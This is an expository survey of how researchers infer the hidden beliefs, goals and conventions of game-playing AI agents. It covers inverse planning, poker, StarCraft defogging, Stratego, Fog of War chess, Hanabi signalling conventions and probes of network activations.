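$$P(b_0, g \mid a_1, \dots, a_T) \;\propto\; P(b_0)\,P(g) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(a_t \mid b_t, g), \qquad P(a \mid b, g) \;\propto\; e^{\beta Q_g(b,\,a)}.$$

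The agent starts with belief $b_0$ and revises it to $b_t$ as it sees new things. $Q_g(b, a)$ is the value of action $a$ to an agent with goal $g$ and belief $b$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the agent picks the best action.

In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested this idea with animations of a student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks share two parking spots, one hidden behind a building. In one animation, the student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People infer that the student wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be behind the building, although it never appears. The inverse-planning model gave similar ratings. A version that assumed the student already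 knew every truck's location matched people's judgments less well.

The experiment measured agreement with human observers. An animated student has no beliefs to check the answers against, so the result doesn't show that inverse planning would recover the beliefs of a real agent.

The first half of the student's path also has more than one explanation. Give the Korean truck a value of 1 and the student's favourite truck a value of $v$, and let the extra walk cost 0.2 on average. A student who gives probability $p$ to finding the favourite should go and look if

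$$pv + (1-p) - 0.2 > 1, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p(v-1) > 0.2.$$

A student who is 90% sure of a slightly better lunch ($v = 1.3$) will go, and so will one who sees a 10% chance of a much better lunch ($v = 4$). The path shows that the product is large enough, but not how much of it comes from belief and how much from desire. Turning back from the Lebanese truck helps to identify the favourite, but many pairs of $p$ and $v$ remain possible.

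The same problem arises with the StarCraft II agent that builds defences against aircraft it has not seen. It may treat an air attack as likely, or as unlikely but disastrous. The final goal of winning is known, but it doesn't determine how heavily the policy weighs each danger. A researcher could separate the two explanations by comparing games in which the agent has scouted the aircraft factory with games in which it hasn't.

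Mixed strategies cause a further difficulty, because the formula predicts how often an agent takes each action from the action's value. At equilibrium in Kuhn poker, betting and checking have equal value for the first player with either the Jack or the King. The formula therefore predicts a bet half the time with either card, whatever the value of $\beta$. An observer holding the Queen who relied on it would assign the Jack a probability of 1/2 after a bet, but the correct probability is 1/4. The error occurs even though the action values are correct, because the formula treats equal values as equal frequencies, while the real frequencies depend on keeping the opponent indifferent.

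Inverse planning once required a researcher to write the model of the agent by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) automates much of this work with a large language model. Given a description of a situation and a question about someone's mind, the language model suggests the relevant variables and their possible values, and estimates the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. If the answer remains uncertain, the program adds variables or includes earlier time steps. The method can therefore be used in situations that nobody has modelled before. However, the probability of an action given a belief and a goal is now a language model's estimate, which may poorly describe a policy trained by self-play.

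### When behaviour reveals nothing

If the policy gives an action the same probability in every hidden state, that probability cancels out of Bayes' rule and the observer's belief does not change. The first player in Kuhn poker can open this way without lowering its expected payoff by checking every card ($a = 0$).

Mutual information measures how much an action reduces an observer's uncertainty on average, in bits. A spectator of Kuhn poker starts with $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits of uncertainty about the first player's card. The opening action removes none of it at $a = 0$ and about 0.69 bits at $a = 1/3$. Both policies are optimal, so an agent's skill does not determine how much its actions reveal.

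An agent can have and use private information even when a particular action reveals none of it. The first player at $a = 0$ takes the same opening action with all three cards, but its response to a later bet depends on the card. A researcher with access to the policy can check this directly, while an opponent has to wait for a decision that depends on the card.

The opposite extreme is a policy that never randomizes. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) discusses this in Fog of War chess, where players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. An opponent who knew a player's deterministic policy could predict every move, and would in effect be playing ordinary chess with the whole board visible. The paper's program, Obscuro, therefore randomizes its play. Over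 10,000 games, it opened as White with the pawn move d4 66.4% of the time and c4 29.6%. Black can't see either pawn from the starting position, but a Black player who knew these frequencies could use them as a prior over White's first move.

Researchers can also train a policy to be easier or harder to read. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, gave one agent a goal that a second agent could not see. They trained the first agent to maximize

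$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \beta\, I(A; G \mid S),$$

where $I(A; G \mid S)$ is the mutual information between action and goal in a given state. This $\beta$ is a weight that the researchers choose. A positive weight rewards actions that reveal the goal, and a negative weight rewards actions that conceal it. The first agent needed no model of the second and no practice with it. In two simple games, the second agent earned more when the first had learned to share its goal and less when the first had learned to hide it.

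An agent whose individual actions hide its goal may still reveal it through the places it visits. Strouse and colleagues therefore tested a second version that used the mutual information between goal and state. Both measures are averages, so a policy with a low score may still reveal its goal clearly in a few situations.

Ataraxos, the Stratego program, had no such term in its training, yet Sokota and colleagues report that players found its pieces hard to identify from their movements and its starting arrangements less predictable than those of humans. Part of the reason may be the training objective, which rewarded variety in the arrangements and penalized the move network for straying too far from random moves. Sokota and colleagues weakened the reward and the penalty as training went on, and found that weakening them too quickly often left the program easy to exploit. The players' remarks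 are impressions, and nobody measured how well an opponent could identify the pieces.

### Scouting and defogging in StarCraft

In Kuhn poker the observer only has to work out which of two cards the opponent holds, but in StarCraft the hidden state includes every enemy building and unit under the fog of war. The StarCraft observer also rarely knows the opponent's policy, so researchers used recorded games to estimate how people usually play.

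*Inferring Strategies from Limited Reconnaissance in Real-time Strategy Games* (2012) presents a model of this kind for the original StarCraft. Hostetler, Dereszynski and colleagues used 509 games between Protoss and Terran, two of the game's three factions, and inferred the Protoss player's units from what the Terran player saw. The model divides the opening into 30-second steps, and at each step the opponent is in one of 30 strategy states. The model learned these states from the data, and each has its own probabilities of producing each type of unit. The units accumulate into an army, and a scout sees part of it.

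The chance of seeing a unit depends on scouting effort, which Hostetler and colleagues define as the share of the opponent's two main building areas that the player has seen in that step. This lets the model learn from what a scout fails to find. In their data, players spotted an existing Robotics Facility with probability 0.37 and a Robotics Support Bay with probability 0.18, so failing to see a Facility is stronger evidence that the opponent doesn't have one. If an observer gave each building even odds beforehand, not seeing it should lower the probability to $0.63/1.63 \approx 0.39$ for the Facility and $0.82/1.82 \approx 0.45$ for the Support Bay.

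In one example, Hostetler and colleagues show how the inference develops during a game they chose partly because the scouting was unusually effective. The Protoss player was preparing to fly a powerful unit, the Reaver, behind enemy lines. At step 6 a scout saw a Robotics Facility, which fits several plans, and the model gave more weight to the usual next building, an Observatory. At step 10 the scout saw a Support Bay, whose only use is to allow Reavers to be built, and the predicted probability of a Reaver rose considerably. The Reaver appeared at step 11.

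They compared their model with a baseline that predicted each unit type's average count from past games, using a higher average once a scout had seen that type. The model had lower error for the two basic military units from the start of scouting. It was worse at counting workers for most of the opening, because nearly everyone builds workers at the same rate and the average is therefore a good prediction. The model also learned at least one false relation, that more scouting makes a cloaked unit called the Observer harder to detect, apparently because Observers usually appear after most scouting has ended.

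Later researchers replaced the hand-built model with neural networks, and the task became known as defogging. In *Forward Modeling for Partial Observation Strategy Games*, Synnaeve, Lin and colleagues (2018) used about 65,000 human games to train networks to predict the number of units of each type in each square of a coarse grid over the map, based on what one player had seen so far. Replays contain both the player's observations and the true counts, so the networks could learn from the correct answers.

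Almost every entry in such a grid is zero, which makes accuracy useless as a measure. *DefogGAN* (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar grid with 67,584 combinations of square and unit type, of which units occupied about 141 on average. A program that predicted an empty map would be right about 99.8% of them. Synnaeve and colleagues therefore report F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted units that exist with the share of existing units that the program predicts, and have a maximum of 1. The table compares one of their networks, with a memory of earlier observations, to the best simple rule for each task. The rules included remembering every unit seen and inferring the buildings that those units require.

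| Prediction for | Hidden units: best rule | Hidden units: network | Enemy building types: best rule | Enemy building types: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the present | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 5 seconds ahead | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 15 seconds ahead | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 30 seconds ahead | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The networks were much better than the rules at locating hidden units, but still far from reliable. When this network predicted where hidden units currently were, more than half of the positions it gave were wrong. Predicting which types of building existed anywhere on the map was easier, and the rules already did it well.

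Synnaeve and colleagues gave the predictions to an existing rule-based StarCraft bot, which played 1,820 games in each condition. It won 61% of games without predictions. When only the part that chose what to build used predictions for 5 seconds ahead, the win rate rose to 66%, the best result among nine combinations. Showing that part the true hidden units also gave 66%. When only the tactical part saw the true units, the win rate fell to 57%. Its rules had been tuned for incomplete information, and better information made its decisions worse. Fluctuating predictions also caused problems, because the army would attack after a low estimate and retreat after a high one. The accuracy of a bot's beliefs therefore has to be assessed separately from how well it uses them, even when anyone can read its rules.

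DefogGAN used more than 33,000 replays of professional games and added a second network that tried to tell predicted maps from real ones. The first network's training gave fooling the second a weight of only 0.001, against 0.999 for matching the true map. Data from Jeong and colleagues also show how much of the map memory alone can fill in. Of the 141 occupied entries, the player could currently see about 82, including their own units. Remembering earlier sightings raised this to 109 but also introduced 7 out-of-date entries. That left about 32 for the network to infer.

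Both defoggers output a single map of expected units, which can't properly express a belief that an army is either in the north or in the south. In such a case, a network that minimizes squared error places half an army in each location, which is never the true state. A spectator could still find the map useful, but a program that plans its moves needs complete states that could occur.

AlphaStar has no separate defogger, so a researcher would have to look for any estimate of the hidden army in the policy network's internal activity. More recent board-game programs keep explicit sets of hidden states because they use them to search ahead.

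### Hidden states in Ataraxos

Like a defogger, Ataraxos's belief network learned from true hidden states, but these came from self-play games instead of human ones. It predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one at a time, conditioning each prediction on the earlier ones, so a sample is a complete arrangement. After placing the opponent's strongest piece on one square, the network can avoid placing it on another.

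Much of the network's input describes behaviour. For each piece, the input includes whether it has ever threatened a known piece of a given rank, moved away from one, declined to attack one or moved to protect another piece. A human player would use similar clues. For example, a hidden piece that runs from a Captain is probably weaker, unless the opponent is bluffing.

The network learned how often such clues are misleading in games where both sides follow Ataraxos's policy. Against a human, it still estimates which pieces Ataraxos would probably have if it had made the same moves. Like the Kuhn poker player who assumes an equilibrium bettor, it could err in either direction. Sokota and colleagues randomly switched off parts of the network during training to help it cope with positions that human opponents might create.

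Sokota and colleagues also used Elo ratings to test how much the learned beliefs matter. With the learned belief network, the search was rated 2218 (95% interval 2177 to 2266). The rating fell to 2148 (2108 to 2188) when they replaced the network with the belief that would be correct if the opponent arranged and moved pieces at random. That belief still accounts for the rules, so a piece that has moved can't be a Bomb or the Flag, but it doesn't use the opponent's choices as evidence. The 70-point difference corresponds to scoring about 60% in direct play, though the intervals overlap and they warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego. Without any search, the move network was rated 2095, so much of the benefit of searching seems not to depend on reading the opponent's behaviour.

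The belief network is unusually easy to study. A researcher can sample a thousand arrangements of pieces from it, count how often a particular piece is the Marshal, and compare the result with the truth. The researcher can also test whether the program uses these beliefs by replacing them and seeing whether the chosen move changes.

The beliefs are only part of the explanation for a move, however. In each turn of the match against Niemeijer, the search played out 1,000 continuations, each 40 moves long, and averaged the results to estimate a value $\hat q$ for each legal move. It then combined these values with the move network's own probabilities $\pi_\theta$ and a random-move policy $\rho$. With the settings from the match, the final probabilities are

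$$\pi_{\text{search}}(m) \;\propto\; e^{45\,\hat q(m)}\; \pi_\theta(m)^{0.91}\; \rho(m)^{0.09},$$

on a scale where a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. An advantage of 0.05 in estimated value multiplies a move's odds by about ten. If the move network already considered that move a hundred times less likely than another, the search will usually still choose the other one. An observer can use the formula to separate what the search contributed from what the network preferred beforehand. The network's preference remains unexplained, and it may reflect beliefs about the hidden pieces that differ from those of the belief network.

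### Hidden states in Obscuro

Obscuro beat the top-ranked Fog of War chess player by 16 games to 4. It lists every position consistent with what it has seen, about 17,000 on average, without using a learned belief network. It also carries over part of its calculations from the previous move. If those calculations cover fewer than 256 of the possible positions, it adds others at random until it has 256, or all of them if there are fewer. It then builds a game tree from the positions it has selected, computes an approximate equilibrium for both players and chooses a move.

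The list shows an observer exactly what the agent could know. If a position is missing, Obscuro's observations have ruled it out. The list doesn't show which positions the program treats as likely, and the random sampling doesn't account for the opponent's probable choices.

Those choices enter at a later stage. In one of its two modes of search, Obscuro gives each starting point $J$ in the tree, meaning a set of positions that the opponent can't tell apart, the weight

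$$\alpha(J) = \frac12\left(\frac{y(J)}{\sum_{J'} y(J')} + \frac1m\right),$$

where $y(J)$ is the probability that the opponent would have played to reach $J$ under the strategy from Obscuro's previous search, and $m$ is the number of starting points. Half of the weight thus follows predicted behaviour and half is uniform. In a 10,000-game test, this version scored 53.3% against one with uniform weights only. In its other mode, the search uses no such weights and guards against whichever starting point is worst.

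The uniform half of $\alpha$ keeps Obscuro from ignoring any possibility, and both modes are designed to limit what the opponent can gain, whatever the true position. $\alpha$ should therefore not be read as Obscuro's belief. Zhang and Sandholm say that the program does not try to model its opponent, and they suggest sampling positions from an opponent model as a future improvement.

Obscuro also has to keep some positions in its tree that it knows to be false. It drops a position only if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled it out. For example, in a game between two copies of the program, White knew the exact position and captured on d6 with a bishop, where Black could have safely recaptured. But Black could not see the White queen. If the queen had been on d1, defending the bishop, recapturing would have cost Black their own queen. The bluff worked because that position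 was still possible from Black's point of view, although White knew it was false. An observer who listed the positions that White considered possible would find only the true one, in which the capture looks like a blunder.

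## Actions that carry messages between partners

In poker and Stratego, a player is worse off when the opponent infers their hidden cards or pieces. Partners in a cooperative game benefit from sharing private information, and self-play can teach them to signal it through ordinary moves. An observer must learn what these signals mean before applying Bayes' rule to the moves, and the meanings may be specific to those partners.

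### Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see every hand but their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two 2s, two 3s, two 4s and one 5, and the team tries to build a stack of each colour from 1 up to 5. On each turn a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint by naming a colour or a rank and pointing out every matching card in one partner's hand. Each hint uses one of eight tokens, and a player can recover a token by discarding. The team loses a life when someone plays a card that doesn't fit its stack, and the third such mistake ends the game with a score of 0. Otherwise the team scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

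Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to reveal the colour and rank of all 25 cards it wants to play. Strong teams therefore have to infer more from a hint than its literal content (what follows from the rules alone). Even beginners do this. If a partner points out a single red card early in the game, most people will play it, because the partner would have little reason to mention it otherwise.

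### What counts as a convention

A hint has a conventional meaning if three conditions hold:

- the sender's choice of hint depends on the hidden cards in some way that goes beyond the hint's literal content;
- the receiver acts differently because of it;
- the partners could have settled on a different meaning instead.

The first two conditions are known as positive signalling and positive listening. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) takes this distinction from earlier work on communication between agents. The third condition goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who described conventions as self-sustaining regularities that settle a choice among alternatives.

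A rule of the game fails the third condition. In Hanabi, for example, a "red" hint points out every red card in a partner's hand, whatever policies the players use. A bluff differs in purpose because it works only if the opponent misreads it, as when a player bets the Jack in Kuhn poker. Partners in Hanabi share one score, so they usually do best when they read each other's actions correctly.

Some actions in Hanabi are informative without being messages. A player who discards a card shows that they didn't know it was playable, and a partner can use that. But the player would have discarded it even if nobody was paying attention. Hints are different, because a hint that the partner ignores wastes a token. Bard and colleagues point out that a team can get stuck without signals, because a player gains nothing by starting to signal when nobody listens, or by starting to listen when nobody signals.

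A move called the finesse shows that even cooperative signals can rely on a false belief. In Bard and colleagues' example, the first player tells the third player, who holds the red 2, that the card is a 2. The third player may take it for the white 2, which is playable, when the red 2 is not. The second player sees the coming mistake, and the best explanation for the hint is that the second player holds the red 1 and should play it first. The third player can then play the red 2, so one hint gets two cards played.

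### One hint with two meanings

Suppose the red stack is empty, and earlier hints have told the receiver that one of their cards is red but not a 2, 3 or 4. Two of the three red 1s are in the discard pile. The card is therefore equally likely to be the last red 1, which is playable now, or the only red 5, which the team will need later. The sender can see which it is and may say "1", say "5" or repeat "red". In this example, playing the red 1 is worth +1, playing the red 5 is worth −1, and keeping either card is worth 0.

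| | Sender's hint for the red 1 | Sender's hint for the red 5 | Receiver's response to "red" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | "red" | "5" | plays the card |
| Pair B | "1" | "red" | keeps the card |

Both receivers play the card after "1" and keep it after "5". Each pair earns $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot 0 = \tfrac12$ on average. The receiver already knew the card was red, so the repeated hint adds no literal information, but it means "play this card" in pair A and "keep this card" in pair B.

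When the pairs exchange partners, the messages lose both meanings. Sender A and receiver B earn 0 because the receiver never plays the card. With sender B and receiver A, the receiver correctly plays the red 1 after "1" but also plays the red 5 after "red", so the average is $\tfrac12 \cdot 1 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-1) = 0$.

A researcher who examined only receiver A would learn that it plays a card after the hint "red", but not that the hint signals a playable card, since the same hint from sender B always points to the 5. Examining only sender A would show when it gives the hint, but not whether a partner plays the card in response. A network trained in self-play both sends and receives hints, so a researcher can study the two together, but the meaning they find holds only for partners who play the same way.

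A third sender could always name the rank. It would earn ½ with either receiver, and an outsider who knew the rules could understand its messages.

### Instructions hidden in arithmetic

Hat-guessing strategies, named after a family of logic puzzles, depart much further from the literal meaning of hints. HatBot, a program described by Bard and colleagues, uses one designed for five players. Each player holds four cards, so there are eight possible instructions: play one of cards 1 to 4 (numbered 0 to 3) or discard one of cards 1 to 4 (numbered 4 to 7). There are also eight kinds of hint, because the sender can name either a colour or a rank to any of four partners.

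Suppose player A looks at the other hands and uses a rule that everyone knows to work out instruction 2 for B, 5 for C, 0 for D and 6 for E. These add up to 13, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 8. If the team has agreed that hint 5 is "name a rank to C", A gives that hint. Player D can see the hands of B, C and E, so D knows that their instructions add up to 13. D subtracts 13 from 5 to get −8, which is equivalent to 0 modulo 8, and so plays the first card. The other three do the same calculation with the hands they can see, and each recovers a different instruction from the same hint.

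A's choice to give C a rank hint depends on all four hands, and the rank A names makes no difference to the code. An observer who didn't know the code would look for the reason among C's cards.

HatBot averaged 22.56 points with five players. WTFWThat, a related program that encodes facts about the cards instead of instructions, averaged 24.89 with five players and 24.83 with four. With two players, where only one partner can decode each hint, WTFWThat averaged 19.45.

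Agents that learn by self-play have taken years to get close. Sokota and colleagues report that the Hanabi version of Ataraxos, the Stratego program, averages 24.65, 24.86, 24.85 and 24.41 with two, three, four and five players when every player searches ahead. They describe these scores as the state of the art for every team size, but the five-player score is lower than WTFWThat's.

### Recovering a convention from play

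The simplest method is to tabulate what a partner does after each action. Bard and colleagues did this for two kinds of learned agent, ACHA and Rainbow. After a hint of any colour, one ACHA agent discarded its fourth card 37% to 45% of the time, compared with 10% of its actions overall. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play. The Rainbow agents mostly gave rank hints, which typically meant that the newest card was playable.

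These tables average over many positions, so a discard might follow a hint because both suit the same kind of position. A more direct test keeps the rest of the receiver's record $s$ fixed, replaces hint $m$ with hint $m'$ and measures how far the action probabilities move:

$$\tfrac12 \sum_a \left|\pi(a \mid s, m) - \pi(a \mid s, m')\right|.$$

For receiver A, replacing "red" with "5" gives the maximum value of 1, and replacing it with "1" gives 0. The receiver therefore treats "red" exactly like "1".

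Measuring a hint's effect on the partner's beliefs can give a different result from measuring its effect on the partner's actions. In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) rewarded agents for hints that moved the partner's estimated belief closer to the true hand. They computed that belief from card counting and the literal meaning of hints. By this measure, the repeated "red" has no effect, even though it determines what the receiver does.

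#### Exchanging partners

Matches between separately trained agents, known as cross-play, test whether a signal means the same thing to both. For two-player policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, the cross-play score averages over both ways of exchanging partners:

$$J_{\text{XP}}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \tfrac12\left[J(\pi_1^1, \pi_2^2) + J(\pi_2^1, \pi_1^2)\right],$$

where $J$ is the expected score and the superscript says which seat the policy fills. Pairs A and B each score ½ in self-play and 0 in cross-play.

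Bard and colleagues found the same pattern in real agents. Ten ACHA agents each scored 20 or more with copies of themselves in the two-player game, but their scores fell sharply when they played with each other, in some cases almost to zero. When the researchers also paired ACHA agents with SmartBot, a program with hand-written rules, SmartBot kept crashing because the ACHA agents made moves that its rules assumed would never happen.

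A good cross-play score is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020) trained five Rainbow agents separately. The agents scored between 17.8 and 19.2 with copies of themselves and between 18.3 and 19.3 with each other, but played very poorly with simple rule-based partners. The training method had led all five to similar habits, not to literal signals. Two copies of HatBot would also score well together, even though its hints aren't literal.

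#### Comparing plays with their literal odds

Cross-play can show that a convention exists, but not what it is or when the agents use it. Fukushima and colleagues developed a measure that applies to individual plays. Before each play, they use the hints and the visible cards to calculate the exact probability that it will fail. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. They prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the receiver uses only the game record, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal content.

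In pair A, the literal probability of failure after "red" is 50%, but the play never fails, so the gap on those plays is 50 percentage points. In pair B, the gap is zero because the receiver plays only after "1", when the hint's literal meaning already guarantees success. The measure therefore misses a convention for keeping cards unless the convention also affects which cards the receiver plays. A positive gap doesn't prove that the partners have an agreed code, since a partner who tends to hint playable cards will also produce a gap.

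### Training that limits arbitrary signals

Other-play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. A researcher first lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important, such as exchanging yellow and blue. In each training game, the method relabels each player's policy separately, with a symmetry drawn at random. Training then maximizes the average score:

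$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi_1, \phi_2}\left[J(\phi_1(\pi^1), \phi_2(\pi^2))\right].$$

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions. They earn 2 if both choose the first or both choose the second, lose 2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and earn 1 if either chooses the third. Self-play settles on the first or the second action. Under other-play, the relabelling swaps those two actions for one player half the time, so either choice averages $\tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-2) = 0$, and the third action is best.

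In Hanabi, other-play rules out a convention such as "yellow means play your fifth card". It doesn't rule out "any colour hint means play your fifth card", because that convention stays the same when colours are swapped. Canaan and colleagues report that other-play agents sometimes learned this convention. Other-play also can't choose between pairs A and B, because colours and ranks are not interchangeable. Forkel and colleagues add that the researcher has to know the symmetries in advance, and that several incompatible policies may all be optimal under other-play.

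Off-belief learning targets the interpretation of past actions directly. Each level of training works as follows:

1. Fix a base policy. At level 1 it chooses legal actions at random.
2. At each decision, work out what the hidden cards would probably be if the base policy had taken all the past actions.
3. Draw a possible hand from that belief.
4. Estimate the value of each action from there, assuming that future play follows the policy being learned, and update the policy.
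5. For the next level, use the finished policy as the new base.

A random player's hints give almost no information beyond their literal content, so a level-1 agent has almost no reason to read more into them. In the red-card example, after hearing "red", it would treat the card as equally likely to be the 1 or the 5. Playing and keeping the card would both be worth 0 on average, and a level-1 sender would do better to name the rank. Both conventions disappear, and the pair still earns ½.

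Recent work suggests that agents can become compatible without such specialized methods. Forkel and colleagues gave a standard algorithm an unusually large reward for acting randomly during training, then had the finished agents always take their most probable action. Separately trained Hanabi agents played almost as well together as with copies of themselves, and better than agents trained with the earlier methods. In another cooperative game, Yokai, a randomness reward large enough to make all the agents converge also made them play extremely badly. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that versions of its agent, R3D2, trained separately by ordinary self-play, also play about as well together as with copies of themselves.

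### Whether compatible play is easier to interpret

At level 1 of off-belief learning, an agent's actions can partly be understood from the rules alone. Fukushima and colleagues measured a convention gap of 1.6 points at this level, so someone who knew only the rules could predict the agent's overall failure rate quite accurately. The gap rose at every level and reached 21.7 points at level 5. The extra signals made the agents harder to understand from the rules but improved their play. Based on the reported averages, about 6% of plays failed at level 1 and about 2% at level 5.

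*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) breaks the gap down by situation and compares the agents with people on hanab.live, a site whose players publish and teach a system of conventions. The table gives the gap in percentage points.

| Situation of the card played | Level 1 | Level 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colour hint has just pointed to it | +1.0 | +40.3 | +40.9 |
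| A rank hint has just pointed to it | +3.7 | +11.9 | +20.1 |
| An earlier hint pointed to it | +1.3 | +6.4 | +16.8 |
| No hint has pointed to it, and it is the newest card | −13.9 | +23.5 | +48.8 |

The first row suggests that colour hints came to mean "play this card", as in pair A, for both level-5 agents and people. The last row shows that even level 1 isn't always easy to predict. It seldom played the newest card without a hint, but when it did, the play failed more often than the literal odds implied. People and agents differed most when a colour hint had just pointed to a different card, as hints do in a finesse. The gap there was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5.

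Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much these signals mattered by blocking them. Whenever an agent was about to play a card in a chosen situation, they made it take its next-best action instead. Because blocking any play can lower the score, they compared the loss with that from blocking the same number of plays at random. Blocking plays in one high-gap situation lowered the score only slightly more than random blocking did, because some of the blocked plays reappeared in other situations. Blocking several such situations together lowered it by 1.84 points, while the losses from blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. Removing one convention at a time would therefore underestimate how much the agents depend on them.

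The evidence that other-play and high-entropy training produce interpretable policies is weaker. Researchers usually evaluate these methods by cross-play score, which shows that agents share a way of playing but not that an outsider could understand it.

### Agents built to show their intentions

A different approach is to design an agent around signals that people already understand. Eger and colleagues built two such agents in 2017. One, Intentional, chooses an action for its human partner to take and gives a hint that should prompt it. The other, Full, also interprets the human's hints as signals to play or discard. They compared both with Outer, which gives informative hints without reasoning about intent. The recorded data cover 2,040 games by 228 people, each game with a randomly assigned agent.

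Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed these games. By literal odds, the cards people played were about equally risky with all three partners, with an average failure probability of 38% to 41%. In practice, 34.4% of people's plays failed with Outer, but only 14.4% failed with the better of the two intent-based agents. The convention gaps were 6.2 and 24.1 points, respectively. Two participants accounted for 53% of the plays, but the difference from Outer also appeared when the researchers compared the same person's games with different partners.

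People evidently acted on these hints more successfully, but the agents' tendency to hint about playable cards could explain much of the improvement. The games don't show whether players could explain what a particular hint meant. Fukushima and colleagues cite a survey study in which 41% of participants thought an agent that hinted by implication was human, compared with 24% for an agent that gave the most informative hint. In another study they cite, people preferred rule-based partners to learned ones even though the two kinds of partner scored similarly.

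## Whether the network represents what it cannot see

Researchers worked out what Hanabi agents' hints meant by studying how the agents played. Researchers with access to the network can also examine its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an observation. This is the most direct way to look for beliefs about what the fog of war hides in AlphaStar or OpenAI Five, because neither has a separate belief network like the one in Ataraxos.

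The claim that a network "represents" the opponent's hidden army can mean three things. The first is that the army is decodable, so an outsider can work it out from the activations. The second is that the network computed an estimate of the army by combining observations, no one of which contained that estimate. The third is that the network uses the estimate to choose its actions. A variable can be decodable even if the network never computed or used it, so each claim needs its own evidence.

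### Probes, baselines and interventions

Probes test whether a variable is decodable. A researcher runs the network through many games, records its activations $x$ at chosen moments and labels each record with the true value of the variable. The researcher then trains the probe to predict the label from $x$, leaving the network itself unchanged, and tests it on new games. The two usual kinds of probe calculate a score for each possible answer:

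$$\text{linear:}\quad Wx + c, \qquad\qquad \text{nonlinear:}\quad W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2 x),$$

where the $W$s and $c$ are learned weights and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The answer with the highest score is the probe's prediction.

Accuracy means little without a comparison. If the opponent has an aircraft factory in 90% of the recorded positions, a probe that always answers "yes" is right 90% of the time. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, therefore measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

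$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{majority}}{1 - \text{majority}},$$

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. In the factory example, a probe with 95% accuracy has a recovery of only one half.

A powerful probe may also compute a variable that the researcher then credits to the network. Given two cards and enough examples, a nonlinear probe could learn to recognize a pair even if the network had only copied the cards. A linear probe can compute much less by itself, so its success is better evidence that the network already represents the variable in an easily decoded form. But either kind can memorize its training examples. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they train the same kind of probe on the same inputs with arbitrary labels. If the probe does equally well on this task, its success with the real labels is little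 evidence about what the network represents.

Two further baselines help show whether the network computed the variable. The first is the same kind of probe trained on the raw observations. If it works just as well, the network may only have passed its input along. This baseline should include earlier observations, because remembering a factory that a scout saw a minute ago is different from inferring one that no scout ever saw. The second is a probe trained on an untrained network, since even random weights can rearrange the input in a way that helps a probe. Li and colleagues made this comparison for Othello-GPT.

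To test whether the network uses the information a probe finds, a researcher has to intervene on the activations. They might shift the activations until the probe's output is "no aircraft factory" and see whether the agent stops building defences against aircraft. Almost any large change can disturb a network, so they should compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the network may not use the variable or may use a different combination of activations to represent it from the one the probe found.

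### Capture the Flag and simulated football

In an early large study, *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which each team tries to steal the other's flag and carry it home. The agents saw only the pixels of their own first-person view. The researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five points in time, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, which gave 200 features. They then trained linear probes to predict these features from the agents' memory, using 4.5 million game situations.

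They scored each probe by how often it would rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 50%. The probe for whether both flags had been dropped away from their bases scored 91%, compared with 70% on an agent trained by ordinary self-play. They also found single units that each closely tracked one fact, including one that was active only when the agent's teammate was carrying a flag. This kind of information was spread over many units after 45,000 training games and concentrated in one by about 200,000.

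A dropped flag or a teammate may be out of view, but every player's screen shows the status of the flags, so the agents didn't need to infer it. Jaderberg and colleagues also mapped which pixels affected a unit that tracked whether an opponent held a flag. In their example, the unit first responded to the opponent carrying the flag, then to the on-screen information after that opponent had lost the flag. Questions about the past, such as "Did I see my teammate recently?", are a better test because the current screen may not answer them. The agents encoded past features particularly well, but this could be memory of what they had seen.

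Jaderberg and colleagues say an agent has "knowledge" of a feature if a linear probe can predict it accurately. By the stricter terms above, this shows only that the feature is decodable.

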